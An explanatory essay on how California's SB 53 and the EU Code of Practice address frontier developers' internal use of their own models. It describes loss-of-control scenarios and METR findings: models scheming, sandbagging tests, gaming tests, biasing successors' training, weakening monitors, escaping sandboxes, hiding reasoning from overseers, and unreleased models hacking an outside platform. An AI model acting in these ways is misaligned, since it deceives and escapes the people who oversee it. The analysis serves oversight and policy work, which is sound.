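# How California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice Cover AI Developers' Internal Use of Their Own Models

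## What internal use is, and why most oversight rules do not address it

Internal use is a developer's use of its own AI model inside the company. At the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, engineers write software with a new model and researchers use it to run experiments, often for weeks or months before any customer has access. Some models are never released to customers. Much of the literature calls this practice "internal deployment", which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it.

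Most AI rules start to apply when a product reaches the market or a customer begins using it. Two texts also cover developers' internal use of their own models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice dates from July 2025, and its Safety and Security chapter ("the Code") covers the most capable models. Legislators care about internal use chiefly because a capable model with wide access to its developer's own systems could escape the developer's control.

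### Internal use in practice

Coding is the most familiar internal use of AI models. Anthropic's staff can connect Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to private code and infrastructure, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI writes about 90% of its internal code, as Kwon and Casper report. The models used for this work are often unavailable outside the company. *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary (Pistillo, 2026), cites OpenAI's own documents showing that the company had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. The commentary also reports that Anthropic gave staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 while still training it, and that a growing number of staff used them as training went on. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in May 2026 that the best models inside the companies were about two months ahead of the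 best public ones.

An agent is a model with tools attached, so that it can work through a long task without a person approving each step. Agents that a developer uses internally can have permissions that no customer's chatbot gets. Kwon and Casper mention permission to read private code, write experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. A researcher might describe an experiment in the evening and find in the morning that an agent has written the code, started the run and summarised the results.

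A developer can also use a model to help build its successor. Google DeepMind has a coding agent, AlphaEvolve, that runs on the company's Gemini models. According to the company, AlphaEvolve made its data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the models AlphaEvolve runs on. Amodei has described Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, set a target of an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. A model can also write the tests for its successor, grade the answers, or monitor other agents for misbehaviour. The Code requires signatories to describe, in the report they write on each model, how they use it to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

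Besides researchers, a developer's legal or personnel department can use an unreleased model. Kwon and Casper also count as internal use a case that looks more like a public service. Elon Musk has written that Grok, the model of his company xAI, will read every post and watch every video on his social network, over 100 million a day, to match users with content. Users don't operate the model in that arrangement, but it determines what they see.

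### Training, testing and sale

On paper, internal use is easy to distinguish from training, testing and release. Training adjusts a model's parameters until it performs well. Testing measures what the model can do and how it behaves. Release, by sale or otherwise, makes the model available to outsiders. Internal use begins when the company relies on the model's output for some other purpose, such as code that goes into a product. Kwon and Casper draw the line at operation, so a tool still in development is not in internal use until it starts doing a job for the company.

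Staff often use a slightly different version of a model from the one customers later buy. The customer version refuses harmful requests and usually comes with content filters and usage limits. The developer's researchers often use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with whatever they ask, because refusals get in the way of research. Employees may also be able to rewrite the standing instructions that govern the model's behaviour, or connect it to new tools.

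In practice, training, testing and use overlap. The Opus 4.6 snapshots were in training and in use during the same period. If engineers test a new coding agent on real tasks and keep the code, they are also using the agent. When an existing model grades its successor's practice answers, the company is using one model to train another. Often there is no launch date to separate these stages either, because a company can keep adjusting a model that has no outside customers week by week without ever declaring a version finished.

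Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a frontier model when it lets an outside party use, copy or modify the model, or build it into other software. The definition, as reproduced in the policy archive AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), excludes access given to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate the model. So a developer can give an outside testing firm access to an unreleased model without deploying it.

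Neither text defines internal use. *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (Inside Global Tech, 2025) notes the gap in SB 53 and suggests that the phrase may refer to updates or modifications to a frontier model. This reading fits poorly with the rest of the statute. Large developers must describe how they review risks before they deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and how they manage the risk that a model in internal use circumvents oversight. Those provisions make little sense if internal use means patching a model, and the statute has separate wording for modified models, so the ordinary meaning fits better. The Code's glossary covers use by the signatory or by anyone else, which on its face includes the developer's own staff.

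### Whom the ordinary oversight duties address

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has an article titled "Human oversight", so a reader looking for a legal duty to keep humans in charge of AI would probably start there. The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. In the European Commission's online text of *Article 3*, a "provider" develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and places it on the market, or puts the system into service, under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes.

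The oversight duties are divided the same way. *Article 14*, in the Commission's current text, requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act describes.

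Suppose a bank buys software to score loan applicants. The software company builds in the means to question and overrule a score, and the bank picks the employees who will do so. This split is sensible because the company cannot know who will use the software, and the bank cannot rebuild it.

A developer that uses a general-purpose model for its own research usually falls outside Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, mainly because they apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify as high-risk because it is part of a product under EU safety legislation, or because its use appears in Annex III of the Act. The law firm Pinsent Masons summarizes that list as eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, immigration, and justice and democratic processes. The list does not include writing code or running machine-learning experiments,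 however capable the model is. Articles 14 and 26 could well apply if a developer used an unreleased model to sift job applications, but not if it used the same model to redesign the training of its successor.

The division into provider and deployer also fits internal use badly, though this is less decisive than it looks. Article 14 presupposes that the provider hands the system to the deployer in a state fit for oversight, but with internal use one company both builds and uses the system. Pistillo argues that the definitions can still accommodate this, since a company can put a system into service "for own use" and can be the deployer of a system it made. Whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer never releases is disputed. But even a court that accepted Pistillo's reading would have no reason to apply Articles 14 and 26 to AI research, because that would still not be a high-risk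 use.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 27 July, an amending regulation took effect that gives businesses more time to comply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. So Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind even the bank.

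The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, with separate duties for their providers. Those duties mostly begin when a provider places a model on the market, meaning when it first makes the model available in the Union. The Code gets its legal weight from that chapter.

### The two texts that reach inside the company

SB 53 is a binding statute that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and that took effect on 1 January 2026. A year before signing it, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have imposed duties before training began, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The statute applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It adds heavier duties for "large" ones, whose revenue together with affiliates exceeded $500 million in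 the previous calendar year. The duties on internal use fall mostly on the large developers. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. Catastrophic risk is roughly a foreseeable risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to OES, and the form includes a question on whether the incident was associated with internal use. Cal OES runs a confidential portal for both kinds of report, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million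 per violation.

The Code is voluntary. Independent experts wrote it, the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board then confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act. Its force comes from *Article 55* of the Act, which is binding and requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models) to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate risks that stem from their development, release or use, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. Providers may rely on the Code to show that they do these things, and those that do not sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Providers report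 to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, and signatories must send it an unredacted copy of their risk framework within five business days of confirming the framework. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

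A signatory therefore does not break the law just by ignoring the Code. But it loses its simplest way of showing that it complies with Article 55, which, unlike the Code, the Commission can enforce.

SB 53 and the EU AI Act use "deploy" differently. Under SB 53, deploying a model means giving it to someone else, while a deployer under the AI Act is someone who uses a system, possibly one of its own making. A company whose engineers code with an unreleased model has therefore not deployed it under SB 53, but may be a deployer under the AI Act. The term "internal use" avoids the confusion that "internal deployment" can cause.

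### Models A and B

Two hypothetical models help show when each rule starts to apply. Suppose an American company with annual revenue above $500 million trains both, using more than 10^26 operations for each. Under SB 53, the company is then a large frontier developer and both models are frontier models. Suppose also that both are capable enough to count as models with systemic risk wherever the AI Act applies.

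The company finishes training Model A by 1 January and immediately starts using it internally. On 1 July, after six months of internal use, as long as GPT-4 had, it releases Model A to customers in the EU and the United States. It finishes training Model B by 1 March and uses it internally from then on, but never releases it. Staff write code with both models, and agents running on them carry out experiments and help train the next generation.

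On 1 May, Model A and Model B are both doing real work with access to the company's systems, and no customer can use either. The only difference is that the company plans to release Model A in July and keep Model B internal. A duty that begins at release therefore applies to Model A from July but never to Model B, however much of the company's research Model B is doing by then.

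## How internal use could lead to loss of control

A developer loses control of a model when its staff can no longer correct, restrict or shut down the model. SB 53 and the Code each describe this in their own legal terms, but the plain definition is enough to explain the concern about Models A and B while only the company uses them. Either model could escape control slowly, by influencing the models and safeguards the company builds next, or quickly, by acting outside the environment the company set up for it.

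### By shaping the next models

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes the slow pathway in the most detail. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues wrote it for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, when little evidence about internal use was public. It presents the pathway as a scenario and does not claim that it has happened.

Loss of control starts with misalignment, meaning that a model's goals differ from those its developer intended. This can happen because the developer rewards the wrong thing in training. If an exercise gives full marks to any program that passes the tests, a model can learn to pass them without solving the problem. It can also happen because behaviour that looked right in training carries over badly to new situations. Stix and colleagues add a more speculative possibility, that a model learns to behave well for the wrong reason, such as pleasing the people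 who rate its answers.

Misalignment alone would often show up in a model's work, and the developer could then fix it. The pathway to loss of control therefore also requires the model to scheme, which Stix and colleagues define as pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically. They expect scheming because of instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that some steps help with almost any long-term goal, such as getting more resources, avoiding interruption and keeping others from changing the goal. Writing a novel and starting a company, for example, both take time and money. If a model has a goal its developers would reject, concealment also helps, because it keeps them from stopping the model. The hypothesis doesn't assume malice or feelings. A scheming model could also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities to avoid extra precautions, so such tests can fail.

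The developer then uses the model for AI research. Researchers are the developer's scarcest and most expensive employees, and a rival that automates their work first could gain a permanent lead. At first the model does small jobs under human direction. As it does these well, the developer gives it larger ones, until it chooses problems, designs experiments and runs them with little supervision.

Stix and colleagues illustrate this with a system whose only instruction is to improve AI research. It cuts the cost of training to a third, so the developers give it harder projects, more resources and more freedom. Then ethics reviews delay its experiments, lawyers raise questions, and people argue about its objectives or try to change them. The system is rewarded for results, and it gets them sooner by working around rules. After enough repetitions, gathering resources and avoiding oversight become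 stable habits that it brings to every task. In the extreme case, they replace its original goal. Nobody intended to build a hostile system, and its record looks excellent for a long time.

By this stage the system also writes much of the code that trains its successors. It may contribute to the safety research meant to find its faults and to the software that monitors agents. It could bias the next model's training, slow a safety project or make the monitoring less sensitive. The next model could then have similar goals and face weaker checks.

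The speed-up makes all of this harder to catch, and Stix and colleagues roughly calculate its size. They start from an estimate that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year, which means that a year from now a developer will need only a third of the computing power to train an equally good model. Suppose an internal model triples that yearly factor, from 3 to 9. Efficiency after *t* years is then 9^t times its starting level, which reaches 3 at *t* = 1/2, so a year's progress would take six months. Each better model also takes over the research from the previous one, so the pace can rise again, and staff have less time to test a model before it starts building the next.

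In the worst case, copies of the system are running throughout the company and at its partners by the time anyone discovers the problem, and the developers may be unable to regain control. Stix and colleagues also warn that a few people at the company could use a powerful internal model to seize power. That would be a different kind of disaster, because somebody would still control the model.

### By leaving the permitted environment

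A model can escape control without influencing any successor. Agents usually run in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files, machines and websites they can reach. If an agent gets out of the sandbox and keeps running, it is beyond the company's control at least until someone notices. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Such agents could use the company's machines for work that nobody assigned, or copy the model's parameters to an outside computer that the company cannot switch off.

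An agent may leave its sandbox only because it needs a file or tool that is outside, so this pathway does not require a second generation of models, faster research or a long-term plan. METR has collected incidents from published documents, private company reports and its own tests, and scored them by how far the agents knowingly overstepped their limits, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or taking resources without permission. Many such incidents could be small and brief, and they amount to loss of control only if the agent keeps going and people cannot stop it once they find out.

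### Why the risk is higher inside the company

A developer's staff get each new model before anyone else does, when people know least about it. Stix and colleagues expect companies to discover many of a model's abilities and faults through this use, sometimes only after something has gone wrong. METR estimated in May 2026 that internal models were two months ahead of public ones, and that lead may be growing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills about models that are difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

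These sources are anonymous and give no measurement for "far more powerful", but public results support their claim. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. According to Mills, people inside both companies are also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, which would make every new frontier model a Model B.

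Giving internal models wide access to a company's systems adds to the risk. Stix and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no public evidence of which permissions companies granted to internal models. Anthropic has since supplied some. *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, describes an upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster, and within about two hours Claude had tested the settings one by one, found the one responsible and confirmed a fix. The work would normally have taken a person two or three days. To do such work, an agent must be able to change things on the machines that train the company's models.

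Safeguards may be weaker as well, and not only in helpful-only versions. A company can start using a model before finishing the safety work. Stix and colleagues point out that safeguards often make a model less useful, so companies are under pressure to relax them. Commercial reasons for caution are also weaker before release, because a public failure damages a company's reputation and loses customers, while a failure in the research department may never become known.

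Finally, outsiders cannot examine a model that only the developer's staff can use. Once a model is on sale, customers, academics and journalists try it, and some of them publish what goes wrong. Governments can also track its abilities through public use.

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR argued that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. At the time, many companies' safety policies, including those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, centred on testing a model before its public release. METR considers that approach sensible for cars or children's toys, where the main danger is to the buyer. But thieves may steal an AI model before its release, or employees may misuse it. An agent with unintended goals may sabotage research, copy itself off the company's hardware or recruit human supporters, possibly even during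 training. METR compared such models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society demands strong security long before anyone uses them.

METR thinks tests before release prevent many harms from outside users and did not want companies to abandon them, but it complained that they miss risks from internal use. If the company tests Model A in June, it may discover a dangerous ability that its agents have had for five months. If it never releases Model B, it would never have to test that model.

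### METR's study of four companies

METR examined this period directly in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they use those models. METR published the results on 19 May in its first Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March.

METR assessed what the agents inside these companies could do, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether an attempt would succeed against the companies' safeguards. It measured the agents' abilities with six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It relied mainly on incidents it had collected to judge whether agents would attempt harmful actions, and gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment. It asked the companies how they monitor agents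 to judge the safeguards, and a METR researcher spent some weeks inside Anthropic testing the monitoring software.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active company investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

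The reassuring part of this conclusion assumes that the company is already investigating or trying to shut something down, which it would do only after suspecting a problem. The finding also applies to the models of February and March, and the ones that Mills's sources described in November are newer.

### How well each premise holds up

The slow pathway requires a model with undetected misaligned goals. METR found that on hard tasks, agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions, some of them egregious, to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Faking a result is very different from hiding a plan for months. The lack of evidence doesn't rule out scheming, since a successful schemer would leave none, but it does little to support the scenario, since there would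 also be none if no model schemed.

So far, the best way to look at a model's plans has been to read the intermediate steps it writes out before acting. METR found that in early 2026 the most advanced models depended on this written reasoning for hard tasks, so a complicated hidden plan would probably have left traces. By November, reading the reasoning may have become less reliable. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning entirely or writing a cover story for the people monitoring them. If they are right, the fact that nobody has seen a long-term schemer is weaker evidence that none exists than it was in the spring.

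The developer must also hand AI research over to the model, and this has largely happened. METR found agents doing significant engineering work at AI companies. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, where Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's code base in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer there now adds eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also tests every new model on the same task, speeding up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude's average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

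In September Anthropic went further and published regular measures of its own automation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means roughly that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, had Claude investigate how staff did them, and had a separate Claude model rate the degree of automation. Because a Claude model rated Claude's contribution, the ratings could be too high or too low, so the rise is more informative than the exact percentage.

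People still make the most important decisions. Anthropic says that Claude lags well behind skilled staff in choosing which problems matter and which results to trust. METR studied the company between August and October and found, according to Globaia's summary, that AI mainly assists researchers and cannot yet make major advances in core model training on its own. So the premise is true of most of the labour but only partly true of deciding its direction.

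The pathway also assumes that a model can steer its successors and their safeguards, which is different from doing research. Models already have access that would let them try. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes to Anthropic's code for bugs and security flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in safety research, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Supervision by the weak model gives worse results than training on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of that gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 in computing costs. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Even so, a misaligned model would have reason to spoil this kind of research.

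To steer its successor on purpose, a model would have to predict how a change in code or data will affect the goals of a model that does not exist yet, and get the change past reviewers. METR found agents significantly weaker at stealth, strategic judgment and anticipating opponents than at engineering. A model could much more easily influence its successor by accident. If a model that learned to cheat on tests also grades its successor's answers, it may reward the same cheating, and a reviewer from the same family of models may miss the fault because it shares it. The fault could then pass from one generation to the next. This is less dangerous than the scenario Stix and colleagues describe, because no model is trying to hide the fault.

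The Apollo report's 2025 calculation of the speed-up was hypothetical, but METR has since estimated the actual speed-up at Anthropic (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Over 11 weeks, a small METR team reviewed the company's data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Twice the pace means a year's progress in six months, as in the Apollo report's hypothetical case, although that report calculated the efficiency of algorithms and METR measured performance on tasks.

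The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks and falling to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Still, METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year.

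Faster progress leaves people less time to notice problems unless checking speeds up too. Some checking does, because models can review code and monitor agents. Human review is harder to speed up, and Anthropic expects it to become the bottleneck if staff cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. Outside review is slower still. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covered the company's August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review came out nearly four months after 15 July. In that time, a company working at twice its old pace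 could make progress that used to take more than seven months.

The last step in the pathway is that people find out too late to recover, and this premise has the least support. METR's study contradicts it for early 2026, at least where the company is already monitoring. The direct pathway depends almost entirely on the same premise. Agents already break out of their sandboxes, so the main uncertainty is how long one could stay out.

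### Objections

People inside an AI company know that its models can be wrong, can read the code they write, and are better placed than any customer to recognise odd behaviour, so they should have fewer accidents from naive trust. Their expertise protects less against a model's hidden faults, because experts can only judge the work they look at, and companies give research to agents so that people don't have to look at every step. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Very good engineers at Anthropic also missed the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. When the company later ran its automated reviewer over past code changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of those bugs. Expertise also does nothing about METR's worry that an employee may misuse a model deliberately.

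A developer can also record everything that happens on its own computers and switch them off, which no regulator or customer can do. The monitoring systems that METR examined caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality, and the METR researcher inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model, got past them with modest effort. The company would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also been monitoring the researcher's notes, as it can monitor a model's written reasoning. METR concluded that defeating the monitors would be very hard for the models of that time. That conclusion depends on the reasoning being honest and readable, and Mills's sources doubt that this is true of the newest models.

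Software also does most of the monitoring at this scale. According to IT之家, Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026, and its live monitoring system had blocked about 0.002% of them, or more than 20,000. A second system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly the 50 most serious go to a person. People therefore review only the cases the software ranks highest. This is not evidence of poor oversight, since most actions are harmless and software can pick out the worst. A company can shut down an agent only if it knows something is wrong, and it may hesitate if half its research depends on the same model. Shutting the model down would not undo any influence it had already had on a successor's training.

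The strongest objection is that a model misbehaving inside a research department may cost its developer money, but it needs some route to the outside to cause a public catastrophe. Companies can make a model much safer by isolating it from the internet, but research agents are useful partly because they are connected. Stix and colleagues note that an automated researcher would need the internet just to read the latest papers. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models have already caused harm outside their developer, in OpenAI's July 2026 incident, when they hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

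Even perfect isolation of the running agents would leave two ways for harm to spread beyond the company. First, someone could steal the model's parameters. METR observes that this risk lasts as long as the company stores them, even if it stops using the model. Second, an internal model could introduce faults into the company's products. The company will never release Model B, but if Model B writes training code for a model that the company does release, that model could carry any faults Model B introduced.

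## What each text counts as loss of control

SB 53's central term is catastrophic risk, which depends on how many people could die or how much property could be lost. A model evading its developer is one way such harm could happen, but a company can lose control of a model without creating a risk that the statute covers. The Code defines loss of control directly, by what people can no longer do with the model, and sets no minimum amount of harm.

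### Catastrophic risk in SB 53

The definition in section 22757.11(c) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. Since "deploy" in this statute means giving the model to a third party, "use" most naturally refers to the developer's own use, so the definition covers Model B from the first day the developer uses it. It also covers storage, and therefore a model that nobody is running but that someone could steal.

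Under SB 53, the disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage. Property can be intangible, so wiped data counts. A separate clause in AGORA's copy of the statute excludes lost share value. If a bank spent $300 million repairing the damage from an attack and lost $20 billion in market value, only the $300 million would count toward the $1 billion.

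All of this harm must arise from a single incident, in which a frontier model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evades the control of its developer or user

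The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that people could easily find elsewhere. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, but only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Without that condition, the exclusion would cover most of the harm an internal agent could cause, because agents always work through other software.

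The list comes from a concern with the risks that AI adds to those of earlier technologies, such as search engines. A working group appointed by Governor Newsom had advised legislators to focus on these added risks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing 18 days before Newsom signed the bill, applied that advice to the list. The committee reasoned that frontier models need little or no human prompting, so they could commit crimes, deceive users or evade control in ways that earlier technologies could not.

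Under SB 53, a model's evasion of its developer's control creates a catastrophic risk only if the developer could foresee a material chance that it would lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The disaster need not happen, and the statute gives no figure for how likely it must be. Suppose Model B evaded its developer's control by copying itself to a rented server, and ran there for a month without harming anyone. If Model B were very good at hacking, the chance of disaster might be easy to foresee. The same escape by a weaker model might create no catastrophic risk.

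A high threshold keeps a statute about disasters from covering minor agent errors, such as opening the wrong folder. But once a capable model is beyond its developer's control, the lack of harm so far is poor evidence of safety. Late amendments also narrowed the bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators responded to the bill's opponents partly by merging a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk and by limiting some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm.

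SB 53 uses the phrase "loss of control" but doesn't define it. The legislature's findings mention it as a possible result of malfunctions, and the incidents that developers must report include loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The phrase probably covers more than evading control, though the two could mean the same thing. Courts usually presume that a legislature means different things by different words, and a model can be out of control without evading anyone, for example because its shutdown software has failed. The committee's analysis also describes loss of control as models operating harmfully without direct human control, which doesn't require evasion. On the broader reading, the statute sets a demanding threshold for the term it defines, while a single injury is enough for loss of control.

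SB 53's whistleblower section slightly widens the definition of catastrophic risk by replacing "frontier model" with "foundation model", a term that has no minimum amount of computing. An employee of a frontier developer could therefore be protected when reporting a danger from a smaller general-purpose model, such as one the company uses to monitor its agents.

### Loss of control in the Code

Appendix 1.4 of the EU Code of Practice defines loss of control as the risk that people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing any one of these abilities is enough, even if nobody is hurt and the model does not escape. A model that people can switch off but cannot retrain would qualify. Because control must be reliable, a model that follows instructions only most of the time would also qualify.

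The Code's wording refers to what people are able to do, so managers who could shut Model B down but hesitate because of the cost have arguably kept control, although the model would keep running.

Under the Code, loss of control may emerge from a model's misalignment with human intent or values, power-seeking, resistance to having its goals changed, deception, self-replication, self-improvement, or reasoning about itself, or from the autonomous creation or improvement of AI models. Internal use could involve any of these, but improving AI models is already part of a research agent's job, as it is for AlphaEvolve. So one of the Code's sources of loss of control can be present in a developer's ordinary work, and the developer still has to judge how much risk it brings.

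Appendix 1.3 has a longer list of things that can give rise to any systemic risk. It includes the ability to automate AI research and development, evade human oversight, plan over long periods and recognise an evaluation. It also includes a tendency to collude with other AI models, which matters when one model monitors another. The list covers a model's circumstances too, such as its access to tools and computing power, its level of human oversight, and whether the company's security could prevent its theft. An agent with access to private code and a training cluster could have most of these features, while a customer's chatbot would have few.

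Developers use internal models more than public ones for AI research, so Pistillo argues that testing whether models can automate that research would matter most for internal models, if the AI Act covers them. The European Commission has written that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive in designating it as a model with systemic risk, though the Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

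Other items on the list, such as the number of business users and the way a developer releases the model, apply only to products. Model B has no outside users, but the rest of the list can still apply to it because the items are only possible sources of risk. The product-specific items do suggest that the drafters mostly had released models in mind.

### Can an internal model pose a systemic risk?

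That suggestion supports an objection based on the AI Act. The Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which Article 3(65), in the European Commission's text, defines by three conditions. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, roughly the companies that build on a model and sell the result. A developer could argue that Model B poses no systemic risk because it has no European customers and nobody builds on it.

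The condition about advanced capabilities gives the developer little help. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, consider whether it covers only types of risk that older models don't pose. That reading would exclude almost every risk, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or spread falsehoods. They conclude, somewhat reluctantly, that the risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models. Loss of control fits this reading well, because it depends on planning, autonomy and deception, which improve as models do. The Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold.

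The condition could cause trouble later, though, because Hacker and colleagues warn that models can lose their classification when stronger ones arrive, even if they are as dangerous as before. If the company kept Model B to monitor its newer agents, Model B could drop out of the category even though its failure as a monitor would be serious.

The condition about the Union market is also easier to meet than it sounds, because the effect on that market can come from either a model's reach or foreseeable harm to safety or public security. Hacker and colleagues note that a narrow reading would count only commercial effects. They prefer a broader reading that treats fundamental rights as part of the market EU law creates, but they accept that an effect on the market still needs separate proof. The choice between these readings matters little for loss of control. If an escaped model shut down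 European banks or hospitals, it would affect the Union market on either reading, even if its developer had never offered it to anyone in Europe.

The developer's best argument is the Act's requirement that a risk spread through the value chain. Hacker and colleagues call this spread "vertical", from a model into the services and applications built on it, and contrast it with the "horizontal" spread of harm among a platform's users. The spread of an escaped model that copies itself from server to server looks horizontal. Model B, however, could pass a fault to a model that the company sells, and then to every product built on that model. Pistillo notes that Recital 110 of the Act mentions models training other models among the risks to consider. Article 3(68) also counts a company that builds its own model into its own system as a "downstream provider", so the value chain can start inside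 the developer.

This answer works for Model B, but it would be weak for an internal model that only proves theorems on an isolated computer. So the objection may hold for some internal models, but it fails as a general rule.

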